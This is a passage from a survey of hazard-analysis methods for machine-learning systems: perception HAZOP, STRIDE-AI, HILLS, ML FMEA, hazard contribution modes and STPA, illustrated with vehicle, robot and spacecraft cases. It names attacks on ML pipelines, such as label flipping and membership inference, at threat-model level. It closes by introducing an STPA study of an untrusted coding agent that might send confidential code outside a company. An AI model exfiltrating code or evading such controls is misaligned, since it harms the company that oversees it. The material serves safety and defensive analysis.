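In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) present another HAZOP for perception, developed at the University of York from a different model. They divide an autonomous vehicle's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and look for failures where understanding passes its results to deciding. Those results form a "world model", the vehicle's current representation of its surroundings. The deciding stage has no other source to check the world model against, so a wrong world model can lead to a wrong decision even if the decision logic is sound.

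Molloy and McDermid reinterpret the guide words as ways in which the world model can differ from the world. "No" means the system misses something relevant, and "as well as" means it detects something that isn't there. "Other than" means it misclassifies an object, as when a Tesla classified the moon as an amber traffic light. Molloy and McDermid drop "before" and "after" and add "intermittent", for objects that the system detects, loses and detects again, or keeps reclassifying.

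The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows the reason for the extra word. The car's software repeatedly changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road, and discarded the history of her movement each time. It registered her as a hazard in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, which is also an example of "late".

An analyst using CV-HAZOP might start with fog and ask what information it removes, whereas one using the York method would start with a missed pedestrian and look for possible causes, such as fog, a dirty lens or poor training data. The York worksheet has columns for causes and the resulting safety requirements, which can include changes to a network's design or training data. For example, Molloy and McDermid suggest that training images should include more places without straight lines and right angles, because networks can learn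 geometric illusions much like those that fool people.

This covers learned behaviour more explicitly than CV-HAZOP does, but the analyst still has to think of the cause. Molloy and McDermid also admit that several of their guide words overlap, and that "no", "less" and "part of" might all reduce to false negatives.

Molloy and McDermid apply the guide words to one function in one driving scenario at a time, such as keeping a car in the centre of its lane. This gives the analyst enough context to judge whether a deviation is dangerous. For example, a phantom truck in the clouds may vanish before the car reacts. It also multiplies the work, and they warn of a combinatorial explosion. They leave the study of common-mode failures, in which one cause affects several parts of the system, to later work, although fog could impair a camera and a laser scanner together.

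## Lifecycle grids for machine learning: STRIDE-AI, HILLS and the ML FMEA

CV-HAZOP follows an image's path to the algorithm, so it does not cover mislabelled training images. Three methods published between 2021 and 2025 start instead from the lifecycle of a learned component, which covers data collection, training, release and maintenance. They divide this lifecycle differently, so they list different failures.

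### STRIDE-AI: assets and the properties they can lose

Threat modelling means working out how an attacker could harm a system before anyone tries. In STRIDE, a widely used method from Microsoft, the analyst looks for six kinds of threat, whose initials form the name. Each threat is the loss of one security property. Mauri and Damiani (2021), in *STRIDE-AI*, redefined the six properties for machine learning:

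| Property | Meaning for a learned component | Threat if it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Users can verify that the model produced an output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information in the lifecycle | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals only its input and output | Information disclosure |
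| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

The grid's other dimension is a list of assets, the things that each stage of the lifecycle produces or uses. Mauri and Damiani's lifecycle runs from requirements through data management, model learning, tuning and deployment to maintenance. For example, data management produces raw data, and model learning uses labelled data. An asset fails when it lacks a property that its stage needs to run correctly. The analyst describes how each asset could fail and matches each failure to one or more of the six properties, which give the threats their names.

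A longer journal version, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022), gives analysts questions to help them describe the failures. They can answer some from the system model, such as what the asset must not do, but they need memory or records to say what has gone wrong with it in the past. So although the assets and properties come from a model, analysts still have to collect some of what they write in the cells.

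Both papers apply the method to a renewable-energy company that predicts equipment failures at its solar farms. A data logger at each power station signs the sensor readings, the company's own platform adds labels, and an outside platform called TOREADOR trains the model. The row for the training data comes out as follows:

| Asset | Properties it needs | Threats | How an attacker could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
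| Training data stream | Authenticity, integrity | Spoofing, tampering | Pose as one platform to the other, or flip labels in the stream |

An attacker might also try to inject false readings, but the analyst can prune that possibility because the false readings would lack a logger's signature. Label flipping stays in because the company adds the labels after the loggers have signed. The analyst states the reason for pruning, so a reviewer can check it.

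The general tables behind the case study are harder to check. The journal version covers 18 assets: eight kinds of data, six parts of the model, and four artefacts such as the hardware design. Each asset has a cell for each of six properties, which makes 108 cells, and 44 are filled. The 64 blanks are not explained, and some conflict with the papers' own examples. Raw data has no entry for integrity, yet its row describes an attacker who secretly modifies raw data, and the 2021 case study assigns integrity to all three of its raw-data assets. The row for labelled data describes attackers who add so many random samples that no model trained on the data can give meaningful results, but it has no entry for availability.

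The oddest blanks concern confidentiality, the one property that Mauri and Damiani define formally. Let *F* be a model trained on a dataset *f*, and let *F′* be a model trained on the same dataset with one entry *e* replaced by a random entry *r*. The dataset is confidential if, for any entry *e*, somebody who observes *F* can learn no more about *e* than somebody who observes *F′*. In a hospital, this would mean that the model's behaviour reveals nothing about a patient that it wouldn't reveal if the patient's record had been left out of the data. A model that classifies each new case by looking up the most similar training record can't meet this standard, because it contains the whole dataset.

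Mauri and Damiani apply this definition to training, validation and augmented data (training data that developers have extended with altered or artificial examples), but their table has no confidentiality entry for any of the three. The journal version does cover the leak under deployed models. It gives them all six properties and mentions membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a record was in the training data. An analyst who starts from the hospital's dataset may therefore miss a leak that one who starts from the deployed model will find. A table that crossed every asset with every property would have prompted both analysts to consider confidentiality.

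Accidents fit the grid less well than attacks do. The journal version recognises that failures can come from a system's design as well as from an adversary, and it lists unrepresentative raw data as a failure mode. The property closest to this failure is availability. The pedestrian detector trained on daytime photographs is available by the definition in the table, because its outputs are far better than random noise. But the journal version also says availability requires that "the learnt boundary is essentially correct", and at night the detector's boundary between pedestrians and everything else is wrong. The journal version's tables also classify defective requirements as denial of service, although the cases they cite involve legal liability and no attacker.

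Mauri and Damiani don't claim completeness. They write that their lifecycle "does not cover all possible developments". In the journal version, they warn that identifying assets "must be considered an ongoing task" and that enumerating every failure at the first attempt is infeasible. They advise analysts to keep updating the failure modes as they learn more about the system and as researchers discover new weaknesses.

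The list of data assets grew from seven to eight between the two versions, with the addition of pre-processed data. One of this asset's failure modes is data leakage. If a team cleans and rescales a whole dataset before setting part of it aside for testing, the training data contain information from the test data, and the model's test score is too high. The 2021 lifecycle already included pre-processing as an activity, so the stages did not change.

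Undated course slides called *STRIDE AI* also include a decommissioning stage after maintenance. Adding a stage enlarges this kind of grid only if the stage brings new assets. If a company sells an old server with the model still on it, the buyer can run the model without permission, but the grid already has a cell for loss of authorisation for a deployed model. The extra stage might still be useful, because it would prompt somebody to think about old servers.

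### HILLS: three levels of an underwater robot

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) start from HAZOP instead of security in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They consider HAZOP successful on relatively simple systems, but consider systems with learned components too complex for it to be applied directly. Their method, HILLS, splits the system into three levels, and a team carries out a HAZOP on each.

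At the system level, the team studies hardware, software and learned components as parts that pass data to one another. At the lifecycle level, it studies how people developed the learned component, including possible mistakes and attacks. At the inner-model level, it studies the neural network itself. If the network has five layers or fewer, the team treats each layer as a node, the HAZOP term for one item under study. For a larger network, it groups layers with a common function into blocks and studies each block.

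The worked example is an underwater robot that has to find a dock and steer into it. A camera sends pictures to YOLO, a neural network that detects and locates objects, and the robot plans its path from the result. Qi and colleagues chose eleven nodes:

| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User, hardware components, data transmission |
| Lifecycle | Data collection, labelling, data preprocessing, hyperparameter setting, model deployment, localisation |
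| Inner model | Feature extraction, object detection |

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes in response to each error. The team began with a diagram of the robot's workflow, which covers only what the robot does in the water. Labelling is a node even though it isn't in that diagram, so somebody had to know that people label training images.

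Qi and colleagues then adapted the guide words. "More" and "less", which in a chemical plant might describe volumes of liquid, now describe amounts of data. "Part of" means that a definition or setting is incomplete. The researchers also added five new words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed", for data that an outside attacker has altered, and "incapable", for data that nobody can label. The following rows come from the three levels:

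| Level and node | Deviation | Result | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System: data transmission | No action | Erratic trajectory | The sensor briefly sends no data | Add acoustic guidance |
| Lifecycle: labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | A person makes a mistake | Check the labels |
| Inner model: feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Dying ReLU problem | The learning rate is too large | Choose a suitable learning rate |

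In the first row, the robot receives no pictures and does nothing, so the current pushes it off course. The result in the second row is a latent hazard, the researchers' term for a problem that can't directly cause an accident because no hardware is involved. The third row concerns the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component of neural networks that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A training step that is too large can make a unit's input negative for every picture, so the unit outputs only zeros and stops learning.

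Qi and colleagues write that HILLS "aims to exhaustively cover all potential hazards". In the same paragraph they admit that the system level may not reveal every hazard, cause or mitigation, which is why they add the lifecycle level. For example, a team working at the system level can record that the network misclassified the dock, but has no node for how people trained it. They similarly justify the inner-model level by arguing that, even after a thorough study of the lifecycle, the network's layers may fail to extract features accurately or classify reliably.

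This is a good argument for adding levels, but neither it nor anything else in the paper establishes that three are enough. The same argument could support a fourth level for the software libraries and chips on which the network runs, since a thorough analysis of layers would miss a fault in the chip's arithmetic. Qi and colleagues sensibly describe the structure as generic and open to adaptation, but this means there is no fixed model to which the word "exhaustively" can refer.

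Their rule for stopping early has a similar flaw. They assume that problems are easier to mitigate at the higher levels, so they let a team skip the inner-model level once it has found and mitigated all hazards at the other levels. But a team can't know that it has found every hazard, and the lower levels exist because the higher ones can miss some.

The guide words also have problems. "Part of", in its new meaning, and the new word "incomplete" both describe something with a piece missing, and the paper distinguishes them only by whether the missing piece belongs to a definition or a data value. The worksheets include the deviation "imprecise extracting", although "imprecise" is on neither the list of new words nor the list of common ones. An unsuitable hyperparameter is treated as a deviation at the lifecycle level but as a cause of poor feature extraction at the inner-model level.

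Overlaps like these would matter less if teams could trace a problem from one level to another. Qi and colleagues propose doing this by matching guide words, so that "no action" at the system level prompts the team to ask about "no localisation" at the level below. The matching works only when the words are identical, and they concede that choosing guide words is "arguably a quite subjective activity" and that experts may use different words for the same cause. They also sketch a network of probabilities to connect threats, causes and mitigations, but its numbers are illustrative, and they regard its practical use as an open challenge.

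None of the eleven nodes covers training as such, or testing. The paper mentions too little training as a possible cause of low accuracy, which an analyst could perhaps record under hyperparameter setting, since developers choose the length of training in advance. But no node obviously fits a misleading test. If the engineers tested the robot only in clear water, it might pass every test and still miss the dock in a muddy harbour. An analyst could record the muddy water and the missed dock under the existing nodes, but not the poor choice of test that allowed the robot to be deployed.

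### The ML FMEA: the pipeline as a production line

Manufacturers also use process FMEA, in which they examine the steps of making a product instead of the product's parts. A team analysing a car door, for example, might ask how the welding step could go wrong. In *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply the same idea to machine learning, treating the developers' pipeline as the production line and the trained model as the product. The researchers work at Torc Robotics, an autonomous vehicle developer, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company.

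The ML FMEA divides the pipeline into eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest data, validate data, preprocess data, train model, tune model, analyze model, deploy model, validate model, and analyze model feedback. For each step, a team asks what value the step is supposed to add and how it might fail to do so. The team then rates how severe the failure would be, how often it will occur and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number. Ratings of 8, 3 and 5, for instance, give 120. The team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

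Schmitt and colleagues also published an open template with the steps, failure modes, causes and best practices already filled in. They print three rows for the preprocessing step, in which developers clean and transform the data before training:

| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values introduces biases | Standardise data cleaning |
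| Incorrect | Insufficient preprocessing | Incorrect scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automate feature engineering |
| Too little | Insufficient preprocessing | Inadequate feature engineering leads to poor performance | Document transformations |

Feature engineering means choosing or calculating the quantities from which a model learns, such as a vehicle's speed worked out from two positions.

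These rows seem to be partly derived from the guide words and partly collected from experience. The guide words suggest combining each step with each word, and the first two steps in the paper's own account fit this pattern, since the data request, or the data, can be incomplete, incorrect or late. The pattern starts to break in the third step, where a security breach takes the place of "incorrect". The later steps contain items such as relying on a single measure of performance, or having no way to return to an earlier version of the software. These entries are useful, but they read like the advice of experienced engineers, and none of the printed guide words would produce them.

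The paper describes 37 failures, with exactly three for at least nine of the steps and six for deployment. Applying "incomplete", "incorrect" and "late" to every step would have produced 33 prompts. One of these, late model validation, could mean that the tests finish after the vehicles are already on the road, a serious failure that isn't among the 37.

The best practices are further evidence that the researchers assembled the rows from existing knowledge. Automated feature engineering would naturally address inadequate feature engineering, but the table above lists it one row higher, beside incorrect scaling. In the training step, the paper's remedy for choosing a wrong algorithm is better hyperparameter settings, which would only tune the wrong algorithm. The researchers suggested more fitting remedies in a public presentation in June 2025, including training several kinds of model and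 comparing the results. Even so, the pairings look like a list of known problems set beside a list of known remedies.

In that presentation, which Torc published as a transcript titled *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, Schmitt said the team had filled in the template by listing all the "permutations and combinations of the failure modes that we could come up with". The template is probably best understood as both a crossing, as "permutations and combinations" suggests, and a collection of what the team "could come up with". Its steps come from a model of the pipeline, while the failures within each step depend on what the team knew or could think of.

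After filling in the template, Schmitt and colleagues noticed that the failures fell into three groups: problems with data, limitations of the model, and limitations in deployment. They plan to study whether these groups could serve as guide words. This would reverse the usual order of a HAZOP, because the guide words would come from failures that people had already collected. They would probably work best at finding more failures of the same kinds.

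The ML FMEA team makes mostly modest claims about coverage. They recommend the template as a "checklist" to ensure developers miss no critical steps, but also describe the method as one part of a larger safety management system. When an audience member asked about unknown unknowns, a speaker replied that the technique wasn't a "silver bullet" and was one tool among many. Schmitt told the same audience that the team didn't have all the answers for every industry, and suggested that each industry, company or research team might have its own pipeline.

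If so, a developer can use the checklist to confirm that they haven't skipped any of Torc's eleven steps, but not to find out whether their own pipeline has a step that Torc's list lacks. The method's creators have already run into this problem. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), which reports how the method went from a concept to something engineers use, describes two additions to the pipeline.

### Where the stages are cut

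The three methods cover roughly the same work, from the first data to the finished system in use. The table below matches their stages by activity, using the journal version of STRIDE-AI and the HILLS nodes for the underwater robot.

| Activity | STRIDE-AI asset | HILLS node | ML FMEA step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is needed | Requirements | None | Collect data requests |
| Gathering data | Raw data | Data collection | Collect data, ingest data |
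| Checking the data | None | None | Validate data |
| Labelling | Labelled data | Labelling | None |
| Preparing the data | Pre-processed data, pre-processing algorithms | Data preprocessing | Preprocess data |
| Choosing settings | Hyperparameters | Hyperparameter setting | Tune model |
| Training | Learning algorithms, trained models | None | Train model |
| Testing | Validation data, held-out test cases | None | Analyze model, validate model |
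| Release | Deployed models | Model deployment | Deploy model |

Suppose a tired annotator labels a thousand pedestrians as lamp posts. HILLS covers this error in a row where the node is labelling, the deviation is "wrong label", and the cause is a person's mistake.

The ML FMEA has no labelling step, and none of the 37 failures in the paper mentions labels. An analyst could stretch the entry for incorrectly collected data to cover bad labels, but in this case the photographs are fine. Label cleaning does appear, as an example of good practice listed beside the failure to handle missing values. At the June event, speakers said that a process FMEA could uncover systematic annotation errors, or even an attacker tampering with labels. It probably could, if somebody thought of labelling while working through another step. The engineers clearly knew about labelling errors, but their list of steps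 has no obvious place for them.

STRIDE-AI includes labelled data as an asset, but that row doesn't fit an annotator's honest mistake. Its failure modes cover people deleting, adding or changing items, and its two properties are authenticity and integrity. Authenticity concerns whether the model really produced an output. Integrity concerns changes by unauthorised parties, and the annotator is authorised. The small grid in the first section failed to place a similar mistake for the same reason. The gap here comes from the grid's properties rather than its stages.

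STRIDE-AI and the ML FMEA list data leakage at different stages of the lifecycle. STRIDE-AI treats it as a failure of pre-processed data, the asset in which the contamination begins. In the ML FMEA, the closest entry is under model validation, where developers may test the model on data that depend on the training data. A reader who combined the two lists could easily count one mistake twice, and a row-by-row comparison might suggest that each list omits a failure the other includes.

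Splitting a stage into more steps can also add rows without covering more failures. The ML FMEA divides data gathering into requesting, collecting and ingesting, and each step has a row for delay. All three delays have the same effect: the model learns from outdated information. A team that merged the steps would cover that effect with one row where Torc has three.

Sometimes, though, dividing the lifecycle into smaller stages reveals a real weakness. In the solar company's case, an analyst who treated recording and labelling as one stage might have noted that the loggers sign the data and concluded that the training set was safe. The analyst would find the attack only by separating the two activities and noticing that the data is signed before it is labelled. A good place to divide stages is where responsibility passes from one group or machine to another, since a safeguard on one side may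 not extend to the other.

Whether a method lists steps or assets also affects which failures analysts notice. A step takes time, so an analyst can ask whether it might finish late, and the ML FMEA has several such entries. STRIDE-AI lists assets such as datasets instead, and it has no row for late data because its six properties don't include being up to date. The effects of a late dataset would appear at a later stage, as a mismatch between what the model learned and the data it receives in use. But an asset list reminds analysts that somebody might steal the hyperparameters or read a model's design from its hardware, and neither is a failure of a step to do its job.

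None of the stage lists meets the conditions of the completeness theorem, because they name activities, which can overlap, and a developer may do something that isn't on the list. Dividing the lifecycle by time would solve both problems. For each version of a model, the first period would end when the first data arrive, the second when training starts, the third at release and the fourth at retirement, and a fifth would cover everything afterwards. If an analyst dates each failure by the moment it begins, every failure falls in exactly one period. The annotator's mistake falls in the second, whether or not labelling is on the list of stages.

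The periods provide this guarantee but give the analyst very little help in finding specific failures. "Something goes wrong between the arrival of the data and the start of training" covers every failure in that period without suggesting any particular one, while "wrong label" could prompt somebody to check the photographs. An analyst could use both, listing the activities as prompts inside each period and leaving a space for failures they don't cover. Failures that accumulate in that space would show where the list needs another entry.

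## Classifying outputs and control actions: hazard contribution modes and STPA

Lifecycle grids sort failures by the stage of a component's development in which they arise. An analyst can also classify only the finished component's outputs, such as predictions or commands to other parts of the system, without examining its internals. This suits neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to interpret. It also makes a complete list more plausible, because there are far fewer ways for a command to be wrong than possible causes of the error.

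### Outputs that are accurate and still dangerous

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies the ways a learned component's output can contribute to a hazardous state in the wider system. It distinguishes these "hazard contribution modes" from failure modes because some failures are harmless, and an output can be dangerous without being a failure. Pai, a safety engineer, had questioned Microsoft's list of failures a few months earlier.

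The scheme sets three limits on an output's error, which is its distance from a reference value such as the true answer or the best action under the training objective. An output is accurate if its error stays within set bounds, inaccurate but acceptable if the error exceeds those bounds but still meets the requirements, and failed if the error exceeds what the requirements allow. The third limit is a safety threshold, which analysts derive from the safety limits of the whole system, so it may differ from the other two.

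Suppose a component in a car estimates the distance to the line at the edge of the lane. Its designers count an estimate as accurate if it is within 5 cm, and the requirements tolerate errors of up to 20 cm. On a narrow road with a concrete barrier beside the line, an estimate more than 3 cm too high might make the car scrape the barrier, while one that is too low only moves the car towards an empty lane.

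| Estimate | Against the accuracy bounds and requirements | Against the safety threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm too high | Accurate | Safe |
| 4 cm too high | Accurate | Unsafe |
| 10 cm too low | Inaccurate but acceptable | Safe |
| 10 cm too high | Inaccurate but acceptable | Unsafe |
| 25 cm too low | Failed | Safe |
| 25 cm too high | Failed | Unsafe |

Smith and colleagues add one more distinction. Performance is expected if developers anticipate it for the inputs that the requirements cover, and it is at least as good as it was in validation, the testing before release. It is unexpected if nobody anticipated it or saw it in validation. Crossing this distinction with the six combinations in the table gives twelve, of which six are hazardous. The researchers then merge inaccurate and failed outputs into one value, "with error", which leaves four modes. Their examples are:

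| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A car measures its distance from a lane marking that road workers have removed | Sensor errors add up, and a car places the lane line farther away than it is |
| Unexpected | An aircraft makes the turn that its training rewards, against the rules of the air | A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

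In the lane-marking example, a component detects lanes and estimates the distance to their boundaries. Its training data contain no temporary or removed markings. When the car reaches roadworks, the component detects the remains of an old line and measures the distance to it correctly. The car then keeps its position relative to a lane that no longer exists, and may drift into an adjacent lane.

The aircraft is a drone that has learned to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. It has learned to bank left because that is a legitimate way to avoid a collision in some situations. Then a piloted aircraft appears at short range, flying straight at the drone. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right, which would take them to opposite sides. If the drone banks left while the pilot correctly banks right,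 they turn towards the same side and may collide, even though the drone has chosen the best action according to its reward.

Looking for hazards by listing errors would miss both examples, because each output matches its reference value. The study of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 argued that faults peculiar to machine learning can only raise a component's error rate, but these two components could cause a crash even with an error rate of zero. Classifying outputs by both accuracy and safety puts such cases in a separate cell.

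The boundaries between the four modes are less firm than they look in the grid. The lane estimate is accurate only relative to the old line, and is badly wrong relative to the lane the car should follow. Whether performance was expected depends on what the developers had in mind. Smith and colleagues say the expected and accurate mode can arise when a safety analysis has identified a dangerous condition but the developers have left it out of the training data or the objective. They say the same omission can also lead to the unexpected and accurate mode. The rules of the air are public, so one could argue that the drone's designers should have expected the head-on encounter.

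The researchers see little conceptual difference between how the expected and unexpected modes cause harm, but the distinction is still useful for choosing remedies. They suggest that developers can largely prevent the expected modes, for example with better training data, whereas the unexpected ones call for more protection during use, such as a monitor that overrides unsafe outputs.

Smith and colleagues write that their characterisation of the modes is "not intended to be complete", and they offer it as a guide to thinking systematically. But they also build a safety argument on the modes, in which showing that developers have dealt with all four is supposed to show that they have dealt with the component's whole contribution to a hazard. This step is valid only if the four modes cover that contribution, and Smith and colleagues concede that the contribution often depends on other components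 too.

The grid also gives analysts little help with timing. If a component produces no estimate, or produces the right one a second late, there is no obvious error to measure. An analyst could call the output failed because it breaks a requirement, but the four modes would not prompt anyone to look for this kind of failure.

### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) explicitly includes missing and late commands. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) presents it as a way to find accidents in which every part works as designed. In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the device. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry system stopped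 until enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the device might find nothing wrong, because the device worked as designed.

An STPA has four steps. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which system states, called hazards, could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, identify the commands that could cause a hazard, and work out scenarios in which this could happen.

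A control loop has a controller, which may be a person or a program, and a process it controls. The controller sends commands, called control actions, and receives feedback. It has a process model, which is its current picture of the process, and a rule for choosing commands. In the Handbook's main example, the controller is a unit that brakes an aircraft automatically after landing. Its process model includes whether the aircraft has landed, which it can infer from weight switches on the wheels. If the switches are wrong, the unit can follow its rule correctly and still brake at the wrong time.

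For every control action, analysts consider four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example for the automatic brake |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The unit does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it |
| Provided | The unit brakes during a normal takeoff |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The unit starts braking too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The unit stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

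Every entry must include a context, such as "during a normal takeoff", because braking is not dangerous in itself. Each entry must also lead to at least one hazard on the analysts' list. Braking too weakly, or harder on one side than the other, counts as "provided".

### What "provably complete" covers

Leveson and Thomas anticipate the question of whether there are more than four types and answer that "these four categories are provably complete", but they give no proof alongside the statement. The closest thing to a proof is in the formal definition in Thomas's 2013 MIT doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*.

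The thesis defines a hazardous control action as a set of four items:

(SC, T, CA, Co)

SC is the controller, T the type, CA the control action and Co the context. The context is a combination of values of variables, such as "the train is moving" and "there is no emergency". The four together count as hazardous only if they can cause a hazard on the list. T is either "provided" or "not provided". Thomas deals with timing separately, by having analysts consider whether a command would be hazardous if it came too early or too late in a given context.

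Completeness is easy to prove with two types, because at any moment a controller is either giving a particular command or not giving it. The other two types in the Handbook give analysts extra prompts but cover no new cases. A late command is one the controller did not provide when the system needed it, and a command that lasts too long is one the controller provided after it should have stopped. A fuller proof would need a formal model of commands over time, such as researchers have built for other sets of failure modes.

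The four types are therefore complete, because every unsafe command fits at least one of them, but they overlap. In a train-door example, Thomas lists opening the doors before the train has stopped as a timing problem, and notes that this is the same as opening them while the train is moving, which is already listed under "provided". Some methods treat early and late commands as special cases of the broader types. Thomas keeps them separate because, in practice, analysts consider more possibilities that way.

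The history of the fourth type supports this choice. Early applications of STPA covered commands that stopped too soon but not ones that went on too long. According to Thomas, "applied too long" was added to the method in 2011, after a more systematic procedure found hazardous actions that earlier work had missed. Analysts had overlooked overlong commands even though these always fit logically under "provided".

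The wording of the types has also changed since the thesis, where "not provided" includes commands that the controller gives but nobody follows. Leveson and Thomas's Handbook leaves these out of the four types and covers them in the last step of the analysis, where scenarios include commands that the process does not carry out properly. Its claim of completeness thus applies to what the controller sends, not to everything that can go wrong in the loop.

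Thomas also makes a stronger claim, about individual entries rather than types. A program can generate every combination of the listed hazards, controllers, control actions, variables and values. Engineers then only have to delete the harmless combinations, because the list is a "superset of the actual hazardous control actions".

The train-door example has four variables with two values each: whether the train is moving or stopped, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform, and whether somebody is in the doorway. They give 2⁴ = 16 contexts. In each context, the controller either provides the command to open the doors or does not, which makes 32 combinations. Not opening the doors is hazardous in five contexts. Four involve a stopped train in an emergency, and the fifth involves a person caught in the doorway at a platform.

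The guarantee covers only the variables and values that the analyst lists. Thomas points out that a door can be partly open, so "door open" and "door closed" are not a complete set of values, though they may look like one. If an analyst added the door's position as a fifth variable with only those two values, the program would generate 64 combinations for the command. Including "partly open" would raise the total to 96, so the shorter list omits 32 combinations, some of which may be dangerous. Thomas describes the method as not infallible because it relies on people to identify the relevant variables and values.

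The list of hazards limits the result in the same way. If the doors stay closed at an ordinary stop, passengers miss their station, but this is not hazardous in the example because inconvenience is not on its list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts who find an important unsafe action with no matching hazard to consider adding or revising a hazard. This is good practice, but it depends on somebody noticing a problem that they would not have found by working through the lists.

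Mistakes in drawing the loops may matter less. If an analyst mislabels a command as feedback, nobody will check it against the four types, but the last step of the analysis also covers missing and delayed feedback, so the same problem should come up there. This kind of overlap makes a taxonomy less tidy, but it helps analysts find problems. It doesn't help with relationships that the drawing omits, and the Handbook acknowledges that a control structure doesn't usually show physical ones, such as how close two parts are or how a fire could spread between them.

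### Where the loop breaks

The last step of STPA is to explain why an unsafe control action, such as a brake command during takeoff, could occur. Thomas's (2024) slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, give this step more structure by dividing scenarios into four classes, according to which parts of the control loop behaved safely and where the problem began.

The running example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it landed. When the legs unfolded during the descent, sensors in the footpads picked up vibration and briefly signalled a touchdown. The computer shut down the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres above the ground, and the fall destroyed it. The sensors and the computer had both worked as specified. The unsafe control action is that the controller shuts down the engines while the lander is in the air,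 and the four classes are different ways to get that result:

| Class | What is true at the start | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | Feedback correctly shows that the lander is in the air | The controller sends the shutdown command anyway |
| Unsafe feedback | The lander is in the air | Feedback does not show this |
| Unsafe control path | The controller does not send the command | The engines receive one anyway |
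| Unsafe process behaviour | The engines do not receive the command | They shut down anyway |

The real accident belongs under unsafe feedback, but analysts who began with unsafe controller behaviour could also have found a way to prevent it. In the slides *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), the analysts don't yet know about the vibrating legs when they consider what would stop the controller from shutting down the engines in mid-air. One answer is a software rule that forbids shutdown without an active sign of landing. According to Thomas, the lander's software lacked such a requirement, and safety assessments based on component failures had overlooked the omission.

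Three yes-or-no questions can turn the classes into an exhaustive division. If a lander's engines stop in mid-air, the first question is whether they received a command to stop. If they did not, the problem is unsafe process behaviour. If they did, the second question is whether the controller sent the command. If it did not, the problem is in the control path. If it did, the third question is whether the feedback showed that the lander was in the air. If so, the controller behaved unsafely, and if not, the feedback was unsafe. A scenario with definite answers falls into exactly one of these four classes.

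A failure in a real system can fit more than one category. Suppose a car's radar correctly reports a pedestrian, but its camera system misses them and the car fails to brake. Thomas allows for conflicting inputs under unsafe controller behaviour, but the camera's report is also unsafe feedback. The category also depends on how the analyst draws the system. If a pedestrian detector trained on daytime photographs is a separate box that reports to a braking controller, missing somebody at night is a feedback problem, but the same miss is unsafe controller behaviour if a single neural network turns pictures directly into brake commands.

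Crossing the four classes with the four types of unsafe control action gives a table of 16 cells, each with a template for the analyst to complete. In the cell for late commands and unsafe feedback, for example, something has happened but the controller learns of it too late. Thomas suggests asking experts on the system for causes, and reports that this took less than 15 minutes on one real project. For more rigour, analysts can go through a general model of a controller, looking for causes in its responsibilities, decision rules and process model. Although the set of classes is closed, the causes within each class are open-ended. The accompanying lists of common causes end in "Etc.", and the slides warn that the examples from real projects are not a checklist.

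### Fourteen applications, and what they found

Thomas lists 14 applications of the new procedure from 2016 to 2024, in fields including nuclear power, spacecraft, aircraft, cars and software at Google and Qualcomm. According to the slides, every application uncovered loss scenarios and causes that people had overlooked. The longer slides repeat the claim and call the overlooked scenarios critical.

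This is encouraging for the new procedure, but it also suggests that earlier analyses, possibly including some that used STPA, missed many causal scenarios. Leveson and Thomas had reported in the Handbook that, in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios those methods found and many more. Those comparisons did not show that STPA found every scenario. Thomas points out that the four scenario classes were already in the Handbook in 2018, and that the new procedure makes them more formal and gives more guidance. Analysts could therefore have had the right categories and still left out important scenarios.

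The record is weaker evidence that the new procedure is better than the old one. The new procedure's inventor reported the results and gives no counts of how many scenarios each project gained. People who return to a system often find something new, whatever method they use. A fairer test would give two similar teams the same system and the same time, with only one team using the new procedure, and compare their scenarios. If every careful second look finds critical omissions, there is little reason to assume that a third would find none.

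Thomas says that the formal structure "can enable mathematical proofs for properties like scenario coverage". The three questions above suggest how one might prove that every scenario has a class, but such a proof would not have helped a team that never thought of the vibrating legs. Thomas also lists disadvantages: the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

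### STPA for a frontier AI system

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the Handbook's method to a hypothetical AI company whose staff use an agent built on a large language model to write code and run experiments. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and the company wants to prevent it from sending confidential code outside the company.

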